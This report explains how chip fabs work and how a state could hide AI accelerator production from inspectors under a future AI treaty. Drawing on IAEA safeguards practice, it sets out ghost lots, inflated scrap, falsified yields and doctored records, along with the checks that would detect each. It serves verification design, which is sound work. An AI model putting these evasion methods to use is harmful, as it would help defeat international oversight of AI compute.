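# Hidden Chip Production Inside a Declared Fab: Diversion Pathways and the Checks That Detect Them

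## How a declared fab works and what it would report

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips. The most advanced fabs make many products, including AI accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models. Training the largest models takes thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies can make them, so proposals for an international agreement on AI tend to focus on the hardware. States would declare their fabs by reporting where each one is and what it produces, and an international inspectorate with access to the sites would check the declarations.

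Hidden production inside a declared fab means making accelerators there and leaving them out of the fab's declaration. The fab's operator would have to falsify its own records, probably with its government's backing. No inspectorate for chips exists, and no agreement requires fabs to report their output to one, so there is no record of cases caught or missed. The evidence comes instead from draft treaties, decades of nuclear inspection, evasion in other fields and how fabs normally work.

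In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because nobody could secretly build a plant of the necessary size and complexity. If they are right, a state that wanted uncounted accelerators would have to make them in a known plant, even if it preferred a secret one.

### From blank wafer to packaging plant

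Every chip starts on a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. The leading fabs use discs 12 inches across and buy them from other firms, so a record of the sale exists outside the fab. Isaacs (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the Semiconductor Industry Association, lists bare wafers among the materials for which chipmakers rely on specialized suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced processors. Its *An Admired Employer* describes how warehouse staff unbox the wafers and put them on conveyor belts to the clean room, the dust-free hall where production takes place.

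A wafer start is a blank wafer that enters production. The industry measures a fab's size in wafer starts per month. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relays press reports that TSMC's three-nanometer production was heading for 180,000 a month. Wafers move through the fab in lots, usually of up to 25, with each lot in one closed plastic carrier. *Semiconductor Fabs II* (2025), an engineer's account of fab operations, explains that the fab assigns each lot a lot number and a device name when the lot starts. The device name identifies the product the wafers will become, and everything the operator later reports about those wafers depends on this entry.

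From here, the fab's central software, called the manufacturing execution system, keeps a record of each lot's past, current and future steps. According to *Semiconductor Fabs II*, whose author has worked only in older fabs, it also tracks individual wafers, the processing each one received and some of the signals the machines produced while running. Automated rail systems usually carry lots between machines, though Semiconductor Digest notes that carrying and loading by hand is "not uncommon". This matters to an inspector because the rail system's log does not record lots carried by hand.

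A fab builds chips by repeating one cycle many times. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a material that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, explains in *Lithography principles* that optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. The wafer then shifts slightly and the machine prints another copy beside the first, until copies cover the whole wafer. Each copy will become one die, a single rectangular chip. Etching then cuts the pattern into the film, and at some layers a machine implants charged atoms to change how the silicon conducts. Every layer of every design needs its own mask, so a fab cannot make an accelerator without the full set of masks for that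 accelerator, whatever device name is on the lot.

Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Fab engineers measure speed in days per mask layer, usually 1 to 1.5. A chip with 100 mask layers would therefore spend 100 to 150 days in the fab, or roughly 14 to 21 weeks. An industry association text on EMSNow gives a similar range of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and an average of about 12 weeks for all chips. Three months is thus a round figure towards the fast end for an accelerator. An operator can speed up a few lots by giving them priority at every machine, but this slows all the others.

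Between steps, engineers inspect and measure wafers to check whether the layers line up and whether particles have landed on them, since a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Some wafers break, some go through the wrong process, and some turn out too badly to be worth finishing. The fab discards these wafers before completion and records them as scrap. The line yield is the share of started wafers that reach the end.

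Wafers that finish processing go to electrical test, where fine needles touch the contacts of each die and the tester records which dies work. The share of working dies on a finished wafer is the die yield. For large chips, die yield is usually much lower than line yield because a larger die has more area where a defect can land.

The finished wafers then go to a packaging plant, which may belong to the same company or to another. Machines there saw each wafer into dies and mount the good ones in packages. In an accelerator's package, the processor die sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from other factories. Assembly, packaging and final testing can add another six weeks, according to EMSNow, and Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives four to six months for fabrication and packaging together. An operator who hides finished wafers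 would still need to have them cut, packaged and tested to get usable accelerators.

### The wafer ledger

Since wafers neither multiply nor evaporate inside a fab, the operator's figures for any period have to satisfy a simple equation:

> starts + opening stock in process = finished wafers + scrap + closing stock in process

Stock in process means the wafers that are somewhere in the line on the day the period begins or ends. An invented reference fab, used here purely as an illustration, shows the proportions. It starts 360,000 wafers a year in 14,400 lots of 25. That is 30,000 a month, one-sixth of the rate TrendForce reports for TSMC's three-nanometer production. With a three-month passage through the line, about 90,000 wafers are in process at any time. The fab scraps 5% of its starts, or 18,000 wafers. If the stock is the same at both ends of the year, the ledger reads:

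> 360,000 + 90,000 = 342,000 + 18,000 + 90,000

The line yield is 95%. Of the 342,000 finished wafers, 72,000 carry accelerators, and the rest carry phone processors and other products that an AI agreement might not restrict.

An agreement on AI would count chips rather than wafers, so the ledger needs a second line:

> finished wafers × die sites per wafer × die yield = good dies

Each accelerator wafer in the reference fab holds 63 dies the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, and 40 of those dies work. The die yield is therefore about 63%, and the year's 72,000 accelerator wafers produce 2,880,000 good dies.

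For some of these terms an inspectorate could find an outside figure to compare. For others it would have only the operator's word.

| Ledger term | Reference fab, per year | What an inspectorate could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 360,000 | Wafer suppliers' sales records |
| Stock in process | 90,000 at each end | A count of carriers on the day |
| Scrap | 18,000 | Nothing, unless the fab keeps the discarded wafers |
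| Finished wafers | 342,000 | Packaging plants' receipts |
| Accelerator share of finished wafers | 72,000 | The device name in the operator's records, unless someone examines the wafers or masks |
| Die sites per wafer | 63 | A count on any finished wafer |
| Die yield | 40 of 63 | Nothing before packaging except the operator's own test data |

Scrap, die yield and the split between products are the weakest entries, but the stronger ones also need qualifying. Fabs use some blank wafers to test and adjust their machines, so wafer purchases exceed wafer starts by a margin that the operator itself reports. A packaging plant's receipts are independent evidence only if the plant is independent of the fab's operator. TSMC runs its own packaging plants, and its account of one, carried by AIwire (2023), describes production information that connects "from wafer to die". Such a link would help an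 inspectorate trace chips from fabrication to packaging, but one company would hold the records for both stages.

Public and commercial data provide a partial check on the fab as a whole. OECD's *The chip landscape* draws on World Fab Watch, a quarterly updated commercial dataset on the location, volume and technical capabilities of wafer fabs worldwide. An operator could hardly declare only half its real capacity without contradicting figures that its suppliers and customers already use, but it could more easily hide a few hundred wafers in a given quarter.

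A fab's ledger can balance even when the fab is hiding production. Suppose the reference fab secretly makes 250 accelerator wafers, enough for 10,000 working dies. If the operator omits them from both starts and finished wafers, both sides of the equation fall by 250 and still agree. If it books them as scrap, the sum on the right does not change. If it understates the die yield, the wafer ledger is true and only the second line is false. The inspectorate can learn more only by measuring a term itself or by finding a record that the operator forgot or could not change. There are many such records. *Semiconductor Fabs II* uses 300 processing steps per lot as an example. At that rate, the reference fab's execution system would log more than four million lot-steps a year, including 3,000 for the ten lots that hold the 250 wafers.

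### What an agreement might require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty text on chip production. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Article VI covers production.

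Under that article, the technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes AI chips or could make them. Tracking would begin at fabrication and continue through testing, packaging, sale and transfer until the chip is installed in a declared data center. The same rule covers the fabrication of high-bandwidth memory. Where tracking is "not feasible or implemented", production of AI chips would stop until the technical body accepted the arrangements. The coalition's executive council could also cap each year's total output, to keep any member from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Chip sales between members would normally be allowed, but every transfer of chip-making equipment would need the council's consensus, because a machine keeps producing chips for years.

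The halt is the provision with the most force against an operator. An operator that failed to make its production trackable would lose the right to produce AI chips, so the fab would be responsible for keeping a checkable ledger. In most inspection systems, a gap in the records leads instead to an argument about what the gap means.

The draft does not, however, specify what such a ledger should contain. It leaves the monitoring methods and the definitions of AI chips and production facilities to an annex that nobody has written. Two provisions in Article V, which covers existing chips, suggest how the ledger might look. The first would count broken and defective chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Applied to wafers, the same rule would give inspectors scrap they could count, rather than only the fab's claim. The second requires states to update their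 registers of chips at least every 90 days, an interval that would suit a fab less well. A lot that took 12 weeks could start the day after one report and ship before the next, so it would never appear in a declared stock figure. Any lot that took 14 weeks or more would still be in the line on at least one reporting date.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, with permanent monitoring of the exits, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to hold a missile. They concede that chips are harder to monitor, since inspectors can tell little about what a chip can do from its appearance. Size also weakens the comparison, because a carrier of 25 wafers would fit in the trunk of a car.

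They are more reassured by how few factories matter. In 2025 most AI chips were made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants supported. The list of plants is already changing. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes Nvidia's move in 2026 to the three-nanometer process, which Google's chips were already using. An agreement that named particular plants would need revising with each generation of chips, which is a good reason for the draft to refer to facilities that could "potentially" make them.

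Other proposals take a similar approach in less detail. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers, and monitoring fabs is one of their ways to establish where each chip originates. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to be enough for now. By their count, six of the eight proposals include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

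All of these remain proposals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and *The Closing Window* (2026) refers to "some future verification regime". Existing reporting duties begin further down the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that US export rules require certain approved data centers to keep inventory logs of their chips and report twice a year. A chip that left the fab uncounted would not appear in any of these logs.

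### Where the false entry goes

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sets out how a state might produce AI chips in secret under an agreement that obliged it to declare both its chips and the machines that make them. Baker offers this as a demonstration that methods from nuclear inspection could be adapted, and not as a policy recommendation. There are three routes:

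- **Under-reported output at declared machines.** The state declares its machines truthfully and understates what they make. Baker's checks are instruments on the machines or their power supply, scrutiny of the fab's purchases, and portal monitoring, which means continuous checking of everything that leaves the site through its exits.
- **Undeclared machines at a declared fab.** Inspectors would search for the machines and compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms. Monitoring of purchases and exits would serve here too, with attention to machine parts coming in as well as chips going out.
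- **Undeclared fabs.** The checks are satellites and other national intelligence, the sales records of equipment and material suppliers, and inspections at short notice of suspect sites.

Hidden production inside a declared fab means under-reported output or production on undeclared machines. Undeclared fabs are more a problem for intelligence agencies than for accountants, and the pathways below do not cover them.

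The other two routes are less distinct in practice than on paper. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as having about 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment on four levels, so a declaration of machines is a long list to verify. TSMC's *Intelligent Operations* describes automated transport that connects several of its large fabs, so a wafer lot could start in one building and finish in another. A declaration would have to specify which buildings the ledger covers before the ledger's totals meant much.

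Within those bounds, there are six diversion pathways, each a complete way to produce, conceal and remove undeclared chips. They differ in which entry they falsify. The size of diversion the inspectorate should aim to catch is a separate choice.

- **Ghost lots:** the operator processes whole lots on declared machines and omits them from starts, and so from every later term.
- **After-hours runs, undeclared tools and connected buildings:** starts and finished wafers are correct for the declared hours, machines and rooms, and omit what the operator makes outside them.
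- **Inflated scrap:** the operator books good wafers as scrap.
- **Split lots:** the operator divides a lot during production and drops some of its wafers from the stock in process.
- **Falsified yield:** the operator understates the die yield and keeps the surplus of working dies.
- **Mislabeled products and front customers:** the total of finished wafers is true, but the operator declares accelerator wafers as another product or for a false buyer.

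## How diversion paths are analyzed and how much hidden production matters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civil nuclear plants since 1962 to check that states do not turn their material into weapons. Its inspectors face much the same difficulty as chip inspectors would. The operator keeps the records, and the operator's government may have something to hide. The agency therefore works out in advance how a state could cheat and what evidence each method would leave, an approach it calls diversion path analysis.

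### From strategy to check

*IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1985) presents inspection as hypothesis testing. The agency assumes that any state might divert material, or move it from its declared peaceful use to a forbidden one. Inspectors then test the particular ways that could happen. If thorough tests support none of them, the agency concludes with high confidence that no diversion took place. The booklet compares this to airport security, where staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. Inspections at a fab would also need to begin without suspicion of the operator, since inspectors would have to start counting wafers long before anyone had made an accusation.

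Analysts start by listing plausible diversion strategies. For each one, they describe the material, its amount and location, the route it would take and how fast it would leave. They then consider how the diversion could be concealed and what anomaly would remain. An anomaly is an observation that does not fit honest operation, such as a missing item, a broken seal or two documents that disagree. Inspectors look for anomalies because they are unlikely to witness the diversion itself. The analysts assign a check that should reveal the anomaly, then estimate how likely the check is to succeed and how soon.

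The booklet applies this to an ordinary power reactor, whose fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. A simplified selection:

| What the state does | How it hides this | Anomaly | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes fresh fuel from the store | Falsifies documents | Documents disagree | Audit of the records |
| Removes spent fuel from the storage pond | Puts dummy assemblies in its place | Wrong composition or radiation | Cameras and radiation measurements |
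| Removes spent fuel from the storage pond | Borrows assemblies from elsewhere | Assemblies missing elsewhere | Simultaneous inspections |
| Makes plutonium secretly in the reactor | Replaces filler rods with uranium rods | Unreported shutdowns or material | Cameras during refueling and a seal on the reactor vessel |

A pathway defeats a check if the reading looks the same as in honest operation, and trips it if the reading shows a discrepancy. Dummy fuel assemblies, for example, defeat a count because the number is right, but trip a radiation measurement. The analysis therefore has to consider each pathway against each check separately.

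Several of these strategies have close counterparts in a fab. An operator with connected buildings could borrow carriers from one to fill gaps in another, so inspectors would have to count both on the same day. A ghost lot resembles secret plutonium production because nothing goes missing from the declared stock, which never included the material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls undeclared production at a declared plant misuse and treats it separately from the diversion of declared material. *Safeguarding sensitive nuclear materials*, a 1993 article by IAEA section heads Shea and Chitumbo, also lists overstated discards among the strategies that inspectors must cover. The equivalent in a fab is overstating the number of scrapped wafers.

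Most anomalies have innocent causes, usually errors in recording or measurement, and the IAEA follows up each one before drawing conclusions. If a seal is broken, for instance, inspectors remeasure the material behind it to check whether any is missing. A fab that logs millions of processing steps a year would produce many such errors. An inspectorate that could not resolve them quickly would either raise false alarms or start to ignore signs of real diversion.

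Estimating the chance of detection is the least certain step. A statistical formula can give it for a random sample of items, but there is no comparable formula for a camera that someone might block. Iamsumang (2010), in *A Framework for Nuclear Facility Safeguard Evaluation*, asked experts to estimate the chances instead. The thesis lists the steps a diverter must get right to evade each safeguard and combines the experts' probabilities for those steps. Its worked example is the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Experts on fabs could give similar estimates, but none has inspected a fab under an AI agreement.

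In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues put the chance of missing a violation at a declared nuclear plant at 10% when all the usual inspections are in place. In their model of the state's choice, experts grade each path for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the state weighs how attractive the path is against the risk of detection. The inspectorate is also worse off if it misses a violation or accuses a state that has complied. A check that closes one route may therefore only push the operator to another, which is a reason to analyze all six pathways in a fab before spending heavily on checks for any one.

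The IAEA now analyzes single plants as part of a wider analysis of every step a state would need to take to obtain weapons material. According to Renda, Kim and colleagues in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, the agency counts a path as plausible if it could yield enough material for one weapon within five years. The equivalent path for chips would run from the fab through packaging to a data center. Five years would be a long horizon for chips, since Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022 and Rubin, two generations later, from 2026.

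Inspectors do not have to prove what missing nuclear material was for. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the objective is to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that without this phrase the standard of proof would be unrealistically high, because inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon. The IAEA's board can also act when inspectors cannot verify that no diversion took place. In Carlson's reading, the board still needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not, and it must look into any reasonable explanation the state offers. An AI agreement with similar wording would let inspectors report missing wafers without having to find the data center where the chips ended up.

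### Significant quantity and timeliness

Inspectors cannot track every gram, so the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. Its glossary lists 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

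These values depend partly on judgment. The IAEA's 1985 booklet says that its detection goals rest on political judgment and consensus as well as technical facts. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the numbers to an advisory group that proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran argues that the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, since a skilled designer needs far less material. The agency's 2022 glossary still lists 8 kilograms for plutonium, the same amount as in the 1985 booklet.

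The chip counterpart is a goal amount, the quantity of hidden production that the inspectorate sets out to detect. It has even less basis in physics. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, but there is no threshold number of accelerators at which computing becomes dangerous. The goal amount therefore has to be based on the scale of AI training that the agreement is meant to prevent.

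This reference tests two amounts, 10,000 and 100,000 working dies of H100 size. A rough calculation shows what they could do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and suppose it achieves 40% of that in practice. Then 10,000 of them running for 100 days would perform:

> 10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. With 100,000 dies the total is 3.5 × 10²⁶, above the 10²⁶ that defines a frontier model in California's 2025 law. Lawmakers set those thresholds for other purposes, and a stricter agreement could well set a smaller goal. The goal would also need revising as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. A state could also use hidden chips alongside declared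 ones, so it might gain from an amount too small to train a large model alone.

The goal also covers timeliness. The IAEA estimates the "conversion time" a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming that the necessary plants already exist and that the state has rehearsed the process. Inspectors should be able to detect a diversion within a time of the same order. For a fab, the equivalent of conversion time is the time from a diverted wafer to a packaged accelerator, assuming that a packaging plant and a supply of memory are ready. The chip figures below use the production times given earlier, and the table pairs nuclear and chip entries only by their order in each list.

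| Diverted nuclear material | Time to weapon parts | Diverted chip product | Time to a packaged accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | Packaged accelerator | None |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | Finished wafer | About 6 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Wafer halfway through the line | 12–16 weeks |
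| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | Blank wafer | 18–26 weeks |

An inspectorate would have about six weeks to find hidden wafers after they left the fab and before packaging was finished. Quarterly reports, like those in the draft treaty's rules for existing chips, would be too infrequent for that, but they would be frequent enough to catch a discrepancy in wafer starts before the wafers became accelerators, as long as someone examined the reports promptly.

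Meeting such deadlines is hard even for the IAEA. Cochran notes that its standard goal for detecting diversion of unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium was one month, although a state with the metal might need only 7 to 10 days to make weapon components. Cochran considers even a month too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Inspectors can have more time with chips, because a state that has packaged its hidden accelerators must still install them and train a model, which can take months. Inspectors who find the accelerators late can still have them shut down, but if the training has finished, the state can copy the model and run it on other machines.

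The speed of a diversion also matters. The agency distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up over a year. The reference fab starts about 40 lots a day, so it could start the ten lots for the smaller goal amount in about six hours, or spread them over a year at fewer than one a month. Frequent visits help against abrupt diversion, but protracted diversion calls for accounts that balance over a whole year.

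### Countable wafers and bulk uranium

A fab mostly avoids the IAEA's hardest accounting problem, which is measurement error. The agency distinguishes item facilities, where all the material stays in discrete objects such as fuel assemblies, from bulk facilities, where it is a powder, liquid or gas. Inspectors at an item facility count the objects, identify them and check them for tampering, but at a bulk facility they have to measure the material, always with some error.

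As a result, a bulk plant's records never exactly match the material in the plant. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for" and tests whether measurement error could explain it. Nuclear Engineering International gives typical uncertainties of 1% to 10% for instruments that read an item's radiation from outside, and 0.1% to 1% for laboratory analysis of a sample. A missing amount smaller than the combined error may not raise an alarm.

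In a large plant, that error can equal enough plutonium for several bombs. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through them. A pilot plant that processed 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, would handle 800 kilograms of plutonium and have a discrepancy of 4 to 8 kilograms. Some commercial plants have ten times the capacity. Cochran estimates that a state with a large plant could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless somebody informed on it.

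If the reference fab's wafer count were that imprecise, the uncertainty would be 1,800 to 3,600 wafers a year, and the 2,500 wafers needed for 100,000 dies could go unnoticed. But wafers can be counted individually, so the ledger should balance exactly if the fab keeps honest records. Somebody has to explain even a single missing wafer, because the discrepancy may come from a clerical mistake but cannot come from rounding.

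This limits how an operator can hide production. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes two kinds of concealment by whether the records are accurate. In "diversion into MUF", the state removes material, records the lower amount truthfully, and blames the gap on measurement error. In "diversion into D", the state leaves the records unchanged, so they overstate the stock, and only an inspector's own measurement of the containers can expose this. Because a fab's count is exact, its operator cannot blame a gap on measurement error and must falsify a record.

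A fab does not perfectly fit the IAEA's definition of an item facility, however, because the definition requires items to remain unaltered in the plant, and a fab alters its wafers. The glossary also warns that a state can adjust its missing material to any figure through discards and waste transfers that inspectors do not verify. A fab's operator could do the same with scrapped wafers, and the reference fab scraps 72 times as many wafers each year as 10,000 dies require.

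Die yield still leaves a fab with some of the uncertainty of a bulk plant, because it varies from wafer to wafer and changes as engineers improve the process. A difference of one working die per wafer adds up to 72,000 dies a year across the reference fab's 72,000 accelerator wafers.

The IAEA's three sizes of falsification apply well to a fab. A gross defect is an item missing all or most of its declared material. In a fab, this might be a lot that is missing or carries the wrong product, which inspectors would detect by opening the carrier and identifying its contents. A partial defect is an item missing a fraction of its material. The fab equivalent might be a carrier that holds 22 wafers instead of 25, which a careful count would reveal. A bias defect is an item missing only a small part of its material. The fab equivalent might be a wafer with slightly more working dies than the operator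 reports. To detect this, the inspectorate must test dies or obtain test data that the operator cannot alter.

### How many wafers the goal amounts take

To turn a goal amount into wafers, the inspectorate needs the number of dies that fit on one wafer. A common approximation, for a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, is:

> die sites ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For the H100's die of 814 square millimeters and a 300-millimeter (12-inch) wafer, this gives:

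> 70,686 / 814 − 942 / 40.3 ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

If 40 of the 63 dies on each wafer are usable, 10,000 usable dies take 250 finished wafers and 100,000 take 2,500. These are 0.07% and 0.7% of the reference fab's annual wafer starts, or 10 and 100 full lots. These figures don't include wafers lost during processing. At the fab's line yield of 95%, the operator would have to start about 263 wafers to finish 250.

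The wafer and die sizes are well established, but the figure of 40 working dies per wafer is an assumption, since chipmakers seldom publish die yields. The smaller amount would take 334 wafers at 30 working dies per wafer and 200 at 50, so the order of magnitude is the same.

Chip design makes a larger difference. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin accelerators each combine two large processor dies in one package. Current lithography machines can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, at once. For a 2026 accelerator with two dies of that size, the formula gives 59 die sites per wafer, of which about 37 produce usable dies at the reference fab's yield. The last two rows of the table also assume, for illustration, that the new accelerator does the work of four H100s.

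| Hidden amount | Wafers if the chip is an H100 | Wafers for a two-die accelerator of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 accelerators | 250 | 541 |
| 100,000 accelerators | 2,500 | 5,406 |
| Computing power of 10,000 H100s | 250 | 136 |
| Computing power of 100,000 H100s | 2,500 | 1,352 |

A given number of hidden accelerators has become easier to find because each one uses more silicon, but a given amount of hidden computing power has become harder to find because each wafer provides more of it. An agreement with a goal set in numbers of chips would therefore allow more hidden computing power with each generation. H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity in units of one H100, would be a better measure, although the inspectorate would then have to lower its goal in wafers whenever a better chip entered production. The later calculations use the H100 figures of 250 and 2,500 wafers.

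### What a sample of lots can find

The reference fab starts 14,400 lots a year, too many to examine one by one. The IAEA has the same problem with drums and fuel assemblies, and draws a random sample. The number of items that its inspectors need to examine is approximately:

> n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here *N* is the number of items on the list, *d* is the number that are false, and *β* is the chance of missing all the false ones. The chance that a sample of *n* items misses any given false item is about 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that it misses all *d* is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Setting that equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

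*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) uses the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. A state would need 15 of them to get the significant quantity of 75 kilograms. For a 50% chance of detection, the formula gives a sample of 4.5 assemblies, so inspectors choose five at random and measure their radiation. They also count all 100, and the plant fails the inspection if even one of the measured assemblies is a dummy.

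In the fab, a false lot is one whose contents do not match its entry in the declared records. The IAEA's usual targets are detection chances of 20%, 50% and 90%. The table adds 95%:

| Chance of picking at least one false lot | Lots to examine if 100 are false | Lots to examine if 10 are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33 | 318 |
| 50% | 100 | 965 |
| 90% | 328 | 2,962 |
| 95% | 425 | 3,728 |

Checking for the larger goal amount is feasible, since it requires examining 425 lots a year, or about eight a week. The smaller one would require examining about 72 a week, more than a quarter of the lots the fab starts, and each examination would delay a lot that the fab wants to process. Calculating the sample size exactly instead of approximating it would save only about one lot here. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation never saves more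 than three items in the cases that matter for nuclear inspection.

Inspectors could reduce the work by drawing their sample from only part of the list. The IAEA already groups similar items and samples each group separately. The reference fab starts about 3,000 accelerator lots a year, and if all the false lots were among them, samples of about 90 and 780 would give the same 95% chance of including at least one. But if the operator had disguised accelerators as phone processors, the false lots would be in a group the inspectors were not sampling.

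These sample sizes also depend on inspectors recognizing a false lot once they have picked it. The IAEA calculates the chance of detection by multiplying the chance of selecting a false item by the chance of identifying it. If inspectors identified only half of the false lots they examined, the samples needed for a 95% chance of detection would double, to about 850 and 7,460. Spreading the diversion over more lots makes a false lot easier to select but harder to identify. If an operator took one wafer from each of 250 lots, a sample of 172 would probably include a false lot, but inspectors would have to notice that its carrier held only 24 wafers and establish that the missing one was not ordinary scrap.

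Inspectors who sample from the operator's list cannot detect a lot that is missing from it, even if they examine all 14,400 declared lots. The IAEA distinguishes between a declaration's correctness (what it contains is true) and its completeness (nothing is missing). In a 1985 booklet, the agency acknowledged that the standard agreement had no specific procedures for verifying completeness. It began work on stronger measures after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, and in 1997 its board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors wider access and more information. At a fab, a check on completeness would have to start from something other than the operator's list, such as the carriers on the factory floor.

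## Ghost lots: wafers that never enter the declared records

A ghost lot is a batch of wafers that the operator processes normally but leaves out of the declared records. It requires 25 blank wafers that nobody has counted as starts, a carrier, and time on every machine along a route of several hundred steps. The operator must also erase the records of that processing or keep them where inspectors do not look. The operator needs no new photomasks, because a fab that openly makes accelerators already has the full set.

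With the reference fab's normal losses, producing the larger goal amount takes about 2,632 hidden wafer starts, or a little over 100 lots. The smaller amount takes 263, or about ten lots.

### Why a lot needs an identity

An operator could try to keep a lot out of the manufacturing execution system, but the fab's automation makes this awkward because a lot without an identity in the system would get no delivery, recipe or corrections to machine settings. The rail system moves a carrier only on an instruction that names the carrier and the next machine. Each machine then needs a recipe, the stored settings for one processing step, which the software selects based on the lot's product and its position on the route. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023), a forecast of fabs' technical needs from an engineers' association, treats adjusting recipes for individual wafers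 as an established capability. It also calls for a move to mandatory automated process control at critical steps, where software corrects a machine's settings using measurements from earlier wafers.

Staff could supply all three by hand. But at 300 steps per lot, 100 lots a year would need 30,000 manual operations, or more than 80 a day. Many technicians would notice something irregular. Ten lots a year would need about eight operations a day, which a small trusted team might manage.

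The operator is more likely to keep two sets of records. The lot appears as an ordinary lot in the system that runs the fab, but the operator removes it from the copy that inspectors see. Technicians on the floor may not know that the lot is hidden, because it looks like any other on their screens. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production, but here inspectors would need to interview the few people who maintain the false copy, and perhaps the planners who know the true totals.

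Deleting a ghost lot from the declared records leaves gaps. A declared lot may have waited two hours for a machine that the records show as idle. A machine's settings may have changed in response to measurements from a wafer that is no longer in the records. Ghost lots also use machine time and power, which inspectors could measure separately. An operator with enough programmers could repair the records by recalculating waiting times and inventing measurements, but every repair would have to agree with every other log.

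Copies of the logs held outside the fab would make this harder, because the operator could not edit them. IEEE wants fabs to exchange more data with their equipment suppliers, but its roadmap also lists companies' reluctance to share data among the industry's main difficulties. An inspectorate therefore could not count on such copies unless the agreement required them.

### Test wafers as cover

Not every wafer in a fab becomes chips. *Pull system for control and dummy wafers* (Chen and Lee, 2003) describes control wafers, which engineers run through a machine to measure things like particles, film thickness and etching rate, and dummy wafers, which spread the heat evenly inside a furnace. The industry calls both kinds non-product wafers or, loosely, test wafers. After use, the fab or an outside company can strip and polish a test wafer for reuse, and it is then called a reclaimed wafer.

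An operator that wanted blank wafers for ghost lots could buy them as test wafers. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), by two members of an industry research consortium, notes that test wafers are almost the same quality as production wafers. It also reports that fabs handled test wafers "manually with only minimal tracking", while automated systems tracked production wafers closely. Fabs may well have improved since then, but IEEE's 2023 roadmap still lists more comprehensive tracing of individual wafers as a challenge.

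Sato (2025), in *Company Research and Analysis Report*, a study of the wafer reclaim company RS Technologies, puts test wafers at around 20% of all wafers that enter a production line. About 80% of them are reclaimed. Applied to the reference fab, these shares give:

> 360,000 product wafers + 90,000 test wafers = 450,000 wafers entering the line

Of the 90,000 test wafers, 72,000 would be reclaimed and 18,000 would be new. The larger goal amount would require 2,632 blanks, equal to about 15% of the fab's legitimate purchases of new test wafers. The smaller amount would require 263, or about 1.5%.

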